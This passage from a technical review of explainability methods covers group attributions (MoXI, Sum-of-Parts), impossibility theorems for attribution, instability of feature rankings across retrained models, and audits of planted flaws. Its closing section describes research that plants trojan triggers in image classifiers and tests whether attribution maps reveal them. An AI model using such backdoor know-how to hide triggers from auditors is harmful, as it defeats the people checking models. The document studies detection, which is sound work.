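The results on photographs are harder to interpret. With 4% of the patches visible, the classifier reached 90% accuracy when MoXI chose the patches, compared with 25% for Shapley values, 4% for attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) and 2% for Grad-CAM. But MoXI chooses each patch to raise confidence as much as possible, and this insertion test rewards patches that do so. A high score shows that the search works well but is weaker evidence of how the classifier treats the full photograph.

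MoXI's greedy search handles redundant features well, but because it adds one patch at a time, it can miss features that work only together. In the three-feature example, it would first add x3, because x1 and x2 have no effect alone. Adding x1 and x2 after that gives an insertion area of 1.50, compared with 2.17 when x1 and x2 come first.

Grouping pixels can also help without any search for interactions. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, look for a part of the image that is enough to preserve the prediction at a fidelity level the user sets. Across six image datasets, rules based on superpixels (small regions of similar pixels) were more effective than rules based on single pixels. FastSHAP, a fast estimator of ordinary Shapley values, did best among the explainers.

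Grouping doesn't always produce better-looking maps. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) compares its own single-feature method with two group methods on pictures of digits and clothes. GroupSHAP, one of the group methods, gave its highest ranks to pixels that looked almost randomly scattered. This comparison was visual, so it is evidence about plausibility.

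### Classifiers built from groups

The second route uses self-attributing neural networks, which add up contributions from subsets of the features. Earlier models of this type differ mainly in which subsets they use. Neural additive models have a small separate network for each feature. BagNet adds up the evidence from fixed patches of an image. FRESH, designed for text, keeps the words with the highest attention scores and trains a second model on only those words.

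You and colleagues argue that these subsets are too small, too rigid or too few. Their model, Sum-of-Parts, learns which groups to use for each input. It has three components:

- The group generator reads the whole input and produces up to 20 masks, each of which keeps 20% of the features.
- The backbone, an existing trained network, makes a prediction from each masked input. Its weights stay frozen.
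- The group selector gives each prediction a weight. It can set weights to exactly zero, so only a few groups need to appear in the explanation.

The output is the weighted sum of the backbone's predictions. If two groups have logits of 8 and 2 for "beagle" and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the final logit is 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2.

You and colleagues train the generator and selector using only the correct labels, so nobody has to mark the groups by hand. The masks are strictly 0 or 1, because a pixel dimmed almost to black could still pass information to the backbone. The cutoff at the top 20% has no useful gradient, so during training they scale each group's prediction by how much of the generator's attention falls inside the group rather than outside it.

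This model differs from the one in their proof that groups can achieve zero error. The proof lets each group contribute its full amount, but here the selector's weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the backbone's predictions. If the backbone is the three-feature function and the groups are {x1, x2} and {x3}, its predictions are 4 and 1, and no weighted average of these equals 5. An average can still give the right class, because only the order of the class scores decides the answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model is accurate.

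### What the groups cost in accuracy

You et al. used three tasks. ImageNet-S consists of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. In CosmoGrid, the model predicts two properties of a simulated universe, and in MultiRC, it judges whether an answer to a question about a text is correct. Most of the baselines are attribution methods that they converted into classifiers by giving the backbone only the top-scoring 20% of features.

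| Model | ImageNet-S, error | CosmoGrid, squared error | MultiRC, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with the full input | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, top 20% | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| RISE, top 20% | 73.2% | 0.036 | 36.6% |
| Archipelago, top 20% | 52.6% | 0.069 | 51.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | not tested | 38.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | not tested | not tested |

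Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error of the self-attributing models on the first two tasks and ties with RISE on the third. But its error on ImageNet-S and its squared error on CosmoGrid are both nearly three times the backbone's. Few developers would accept that much extra error unless they badly needed the explanation.

The comparison also favours Sum-of-Parts in some ways. Its 20 groups can together cover the whole image, while each converted method gets one group. In a separate experiment, using two groups instead of five raised the error on ImageNet-S by 6 percentage points. That increase would put Sum-of-Parts at about 33%, slightly worse than SHAP with a single group. For photographs, the comparison used a simplified FRESH that doesn't train the second model, and BagNet has an older type of backbone.

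### Testing a model that explains itself

You et al. report a perfect fidelity score of zero for Sum-of-Parts, because its group scores add up exactly to its output. No method for explaining already trained models scored zero, although SHAP came close on ImageNet-S with 0.015. Like completeness, the measure checks only the total, so any model that adds up group predictions would get the same score, however arbitrary its groups.

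They also adapted the insertion and deletion tests to groups by growing or shrinking all the groups together. Sum-of-Parts did best on insertion for all three tasks. On deletion, where lower scores are better, it did best on ImageNet-S (0.109) and worst on MultiRC (0.949).

They argue that deletion favours models that rely on a few features. If one model uses a single flower and another uses several, removing one flower affects the first model's prediction more, even if both explanations are accurate. This is a fair objection to comparing different models by deletion, and it also applies to insertion. Each row of their results is a different classifier, so the tests partly measure how robust the classifiers are.

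Another worry is that a group's shape might reveal the class, like the hole in the shape of a 7 in the section on removal tests. To check this, You and colleagues trained other networks to guess the label from the masks alone. A convolutional network scored 0.10% on masks from Sum-of-Parts, about the same as chance, and 13.4% on masks from FullGrad, a gradient-based method.

They conclude that the groups don't leak the label. However, a simple linear model scored 2.62% on the same masks, about 26 times chance, so the groups do leak the label slightly. Most of the other methods had similar scores with the linear model.

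### What "faithful by construction" covers

You et al. call the explanation faithful by construction, which is correct for the final sum. If the explanation assigns a group a contribution of 5.6, then exactly 5.6 of the logit came from that group's term.

The explanation doesn't show why the generator keeps some patches and leaves out others. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. The generator takes the whole image as input, so it could in effect classify the image as "dog" and then keep only patches of the dog. The backbone would then receive patches of the dog in every group, and the explanation would show several groups that support "dog" but not why the cat was left out. The tests on mask shapes wouldn't detect this, because the information is in the pixels that the generator keeps.

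The explanation also leaves out what happens within each group. On ImageNet-S, each group contains about 39 of the 196 patches, and a whole vision transformer turns them into one logit. That logit doesn't show which patches interacted or whether some were irrelevant.

The contributions also don't predict what happens if we black out a group in the photograph. Dropping that group's term from the sum lowers the logit by 5.6, but the generator has to process the edited photograph again. It may produce different groups, and the selector may change all the weights.

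The backbone may also respond unreliably to masked images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model was trained to handle inputs changed in that way. Sum-of-Parts keeps its backbone frozen, so the backbone never adapts to inputs that show only a fifth of the image. You et al. reply that vision transformers cope well with missing patches, which is more convincing for ImageNet-S than for CosmoGrid, where the backbone is a convolutional network.

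A masked image can produce the right answer in a different way from the full image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares the network's hidden activity on the clean and altered images as well as its outputs. The same check would be useful for Sum-of-Parts. If a group produced the same class as the full photograph through very different activity, its score would describe Sum-of-Parts accurately but would be weak evidence of how the original backbone classified the photograph.

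### A case from cosmology

You et al. worked with cosmologists to study maps of how matter is spread across the sky. Networks can use these maps to estimate Ωm, the density of matter in the universe, and σ8, how unevenly that matter is distributed. The cosmologists wanted to know which structures in the maps are most important for these estimates.

The groups often contained voids (large areas with little matter) or clusters (small areas with a lot). On average, voids had a weight of 50.7% in predictions of Ωm and 41.5% in predictions of σ8, compared with 34.0% and 28.5% for clusters. In many predictions, the selector gave a single void 100% of the weight. The higher weight of voids agrees with an earlier study that found them to be the most important feature in maps with little noise.

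In the evaluation, a group counts as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are very bright, so nearly all of the group can be something else. For a void, more than 60% of the pixels must be darker than average. The 34.0% weight for clusters is therefore the weight of groups that contain some cluster pixels, and the explanation can't separate those pixels from their surroundings.

The weights also describe Sum-of-Parts, whose squared error on these maps is nearly three times the backbone's. The backbone may use voids and clusters differently. Cosmologists could test this by altering only the voids in the simulated maps and measuring how much the backbone's estimates change.

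## Do group scores let a user predict what the model will do?

Auditors may use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They can also use them to look for a change to an input that would alter the decision, a problem researchers call algorithmic recourse.

Group scores clearly help a user predict what happens when features are reset to the baseline. Suppose a lender approves applications for which 4·x1·x2 + x3 is at least 2.5, and an applicant at (1,1,1) has an output of 5. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1, so they predict that resetting x1 to its baseline of 0 would leave an output of 3, enough for approval. Scores of 4 for the pair and 1 for x3 correctly predict an output of 1, which means rejection. But audits often concern other changes, such as a slightly higher income.

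### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for such changes, a user of Integrated Gradients or SHAP may do no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity here requires only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

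They treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user has two candidate descriptions of how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees the scores and chooses a description, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the description. The theorem says

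specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black image usually does. Second, the models that the user considers possible must include functions that follow either description near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

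### Two models with the same score

A graph can show the idea of the proof, with one feature on the horizontal axis, the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. Model A is a straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Model B also starts at (0, 0) but rises faster, reaching 1.2 at x = 0.8. It then falls with a slope of −1, so it also passes through (1, 1).

Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. A user who predicts the direction of change from the score alone will therefore be wrong about one of the models.

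Two models can also get different scores even though they behave identically near the input. If model C matches A from x = 0.8 upwards but outputs −4 at the baseline, its feature scores 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature can have any score, however the model behaves near the input. They keep that behaviour fixed and change the function's slope farther from the input until the score has the value they want. For models with several features, they add together one such function per feature, and each feature keeps its own score because the attribution method is linear.

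They also study a simple family of models, f = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their calculation leaves out the baseline's average, so it is valid only if that average is zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

### The experiments on eight datasets

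The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations and abalone ages) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples for each dataset.

To get the correct answers, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, using 20 values. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above or below its current value. For reliance, they checked whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the scores, using 40 cutoffs.

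Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. The paper presents these results as curves without summary numbers, so it is hard to say exactly how large the differences were.

The image results are less relevant to an audit than the table results, because an auditor would ask about the whole watermark and the image tests changed only ten sampled pixels, one at a time. Changing a single pixel probably has little effect on the output.

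### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. They analyse a simple test that randomly changes the suspect features and gives a positive result if any change raises the output. If the model doesn't respond to these features, the test can't give a false positive. Its chance of detecting a real effect depends on how quickly the output can change.

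In the paper's example, an auditor changes ten watermark pixels by up to 5% each and looks for an effect of at least 1%. The output can change by no more than the pixel that changes most. An estimated 20,000 runs would give a 90% chance of finding the effect. By the same formula, one pixel would need five runs, and 20 pixels would need over 200 million.

Even this is too optimistic for the worst case, because the formula assumes that the effect peaks well inside the range of changes. Suppose the model responds only when all ten pixels change by nearly the full 5%. Half of the peak then lies outside the range for each pixel, so a random run is 2¹⁰ times less likely to find the effect. A 90% chance of finding it would take about 22 million runs.

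An auditor with a specific suspicion needs far fewer runs. To find out whether a watermark changes the diagnosis, the auditor can add it to images that lack it and count how many predictions change. This takes two runs per image, but someone has to think of the watermark first. For the loan applicant at (1,0,1), one more run shows that gaining x2 would raise the output from 1 to 5.

### What the theorem leaves open

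The strongest objection to the theorem is that nobody chooses a trained network to make the user's predictions fail, and training may favour functions for which the scores are informative. The experiments partly address this objection, but they cover only two tasks and fairly small networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the class of models can also avoid the problem. For example, the usual attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. However, limiting how steep the model can be is not enough.

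They also give the plain gradient as an exception, because it describes the effect of infinitesimal changes. They state that for some small distance it perfectly separates features that have an effect from features that don't. But that distance depends on the model, and their proof uses the same one for all models. At a sharply curved minimum, the gradient is zero, but a small step can still raise the output noticeably. A guarantee at a fixed distance therefore needs a limit on curvature.

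The theorem also doesn't cover resetting a feature to the baseline, because that change lies outside the range in its assumptions. In the one-feature graph, the score of 1 correctly predicts that the reset would lower the output by 1 in both A and B. When several features interact, predictions from single-feature scores can be wrong, and group scores can correct them.

### Do interaction scores escape?

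Group scores don't appear to let a user predict what the model will do, although this is an inference from the definitions that Bilodeau and colleagues don't state. Harsanyi dividends, and all indices calculated from them, can't distinguish two models that give the same output under every mask, however much the models differ on other inputs.

For example, compare f = 4·x1·x2 + x3 with

g = 4·x1·x2 + x3 + 10·x1·(1 − x1)

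The extra term is zero when x1 is 0 or 1, so f and g agree on all eight masks. Both have a dividend of 4 for x1 and x2 together and a dividend of 1 for x3. But lowering x1 from 1 to 0.9 reduces f from 5 to 4.6 and raises g from 5 to 5.5. A user can't predict which will happen from the list of interactions, even though it is complete and exact.

Integrated Hessians uses values between the masks, but it also gives f and g the same scores. The extra term depends on one feature and is zero at both ends of the path, so its contributions cancel.

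The models in the theorem's proof are sums of one-feature functions, so they have no interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap would give every pair and larger group in them a score of zero and leave the single scores unchanged. Those zeros don't help a user tell the models apart, so the same limit applies to these indices.

Even when every feature is either 0 or 1, a full list of dividends can leave out the change that matters. For the loan applicant at (1,0,1), masking cannot change x2, so the only nonzero dividend is x3's, which is 1.

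One remedy is to use the application that the person hopes to submit, (1,1,1), as the baseline. The score of x2 is then −4, meaning that its absence lowers the model's output by 4. This is most useful when the proposed change involves several features and the user wants to know which of them matter. For a single feature, running the model once gives the same answer.

A complete list of dividends predicts the result of deleting any set of words, but not the result of replacing "good" with "fine", because no mask contains the new word.

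### Equally good models can rank features differently

So far the model has stayed the same, but many lenders and hospitals retrain theirs regularly. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They call a ranking faithful if it agrees with the scores of the model it explains, stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

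The four-line proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, one trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. This is called the Rashomon property. If a fixed ranking puts income above debt, for example, it contradicts any model that scores debt higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

Two equally accurate models may use income and debt differently, and faithful scores should then differ too. A difference in scores between such models therefore doesn't show that the attributions are unfaithful to the model they explain.

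Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features switched order in more than 10% of the models. They call this figure conservative because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs. But a dataset counts if just one pair does this, so datasets with many correlated pairs have more chances to cross the threshold by luck. That may partly explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

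They write in their abstract that ranking a collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip", but their results show that this happens only when the two features are also similarly important. In real loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none had an unstable ranking. But in a simulated lender with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models was used to explain it.

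Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over about 25 models and report ties between features that the average can't separate. This is a reason to report correlated features together even if they don't interact. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so an auditor investigating one deployed model still needs that model's own scores.

They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. For the main theorem, this establishes that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that real models have the property. Their argument that real models almost always have it includes a step they describe as informal. In one of their tests, boosted trees trained without random sampling produced the same ranking all 50 times.

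The formulas for how unequal the scores become need more assumptions. One is that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. In the paper's tests, the ratio of score to split count varied across features, with a standard deviation of 35% to 66% of its average. The formal check was still useful because it exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the assumptions.

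The preprint also says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is incorrect, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from such scores.

### Finding planted flaws

The most direct evidence about audits comes from experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and check whether attributions reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed the flaw by querying the models directly, and counted a model as flawed if adding the planted signal moved more than 85% of predictions to the class linked with it, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

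They then made saliency maps for images that contained the tag. The table shows how similar these maps were to a map of the tag alone, where 1 means identical. The first number in each cell is for a model that relied on the tag, and the second is for a model that didn't.

| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
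| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but nearly as strongly when the model ignores it. On dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag better for the normal model than for the model that used the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

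Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation or a warning, the median answer was 4 for both the normal and the flawed model. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the flawed one. The maps may have made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the flawed model.

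Warning participants about possible flaws didn't change either median for SmoothGrad. The only group that rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2, had both a warning and a method that measures the effect of a concept chosen in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) takes the more optimistic view that some explanations may be effective for detecting spurious correlations the user doesn't know about in advance. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

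In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer. They ran 16 attribution methods on images with a visible trigger patch and compared each attribution map with the patch's location. Most did little or no better than an edge detector.

This seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores on painted patches reported earlier, but the measures and patches differ. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches and varied the colours. They also compared each map with the whole patch, which may give a low score to a faithful map that shows only the parts the network uses.

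Attributions also require an image that already contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore tested seven methods that create images meant to make the network give a chosen wrong answer, and asked people to identify the trigger from those images. The best method uses an image generator to design patches that fool the network. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that a modified version of this method set a new record on the same benchmark.

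Some of the trojans depend on an interaction. A green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan 98% of the time, but the researchers trained the network to ignore the star on other objects. A saliency map that highlights the star doesn't show that the wallet matters too, but a correct group score for the star and the wallet would. Casper and colleagues measured only whether the maps found the patch, so their experiment doesn't show whether group scores would help people find the full rule.
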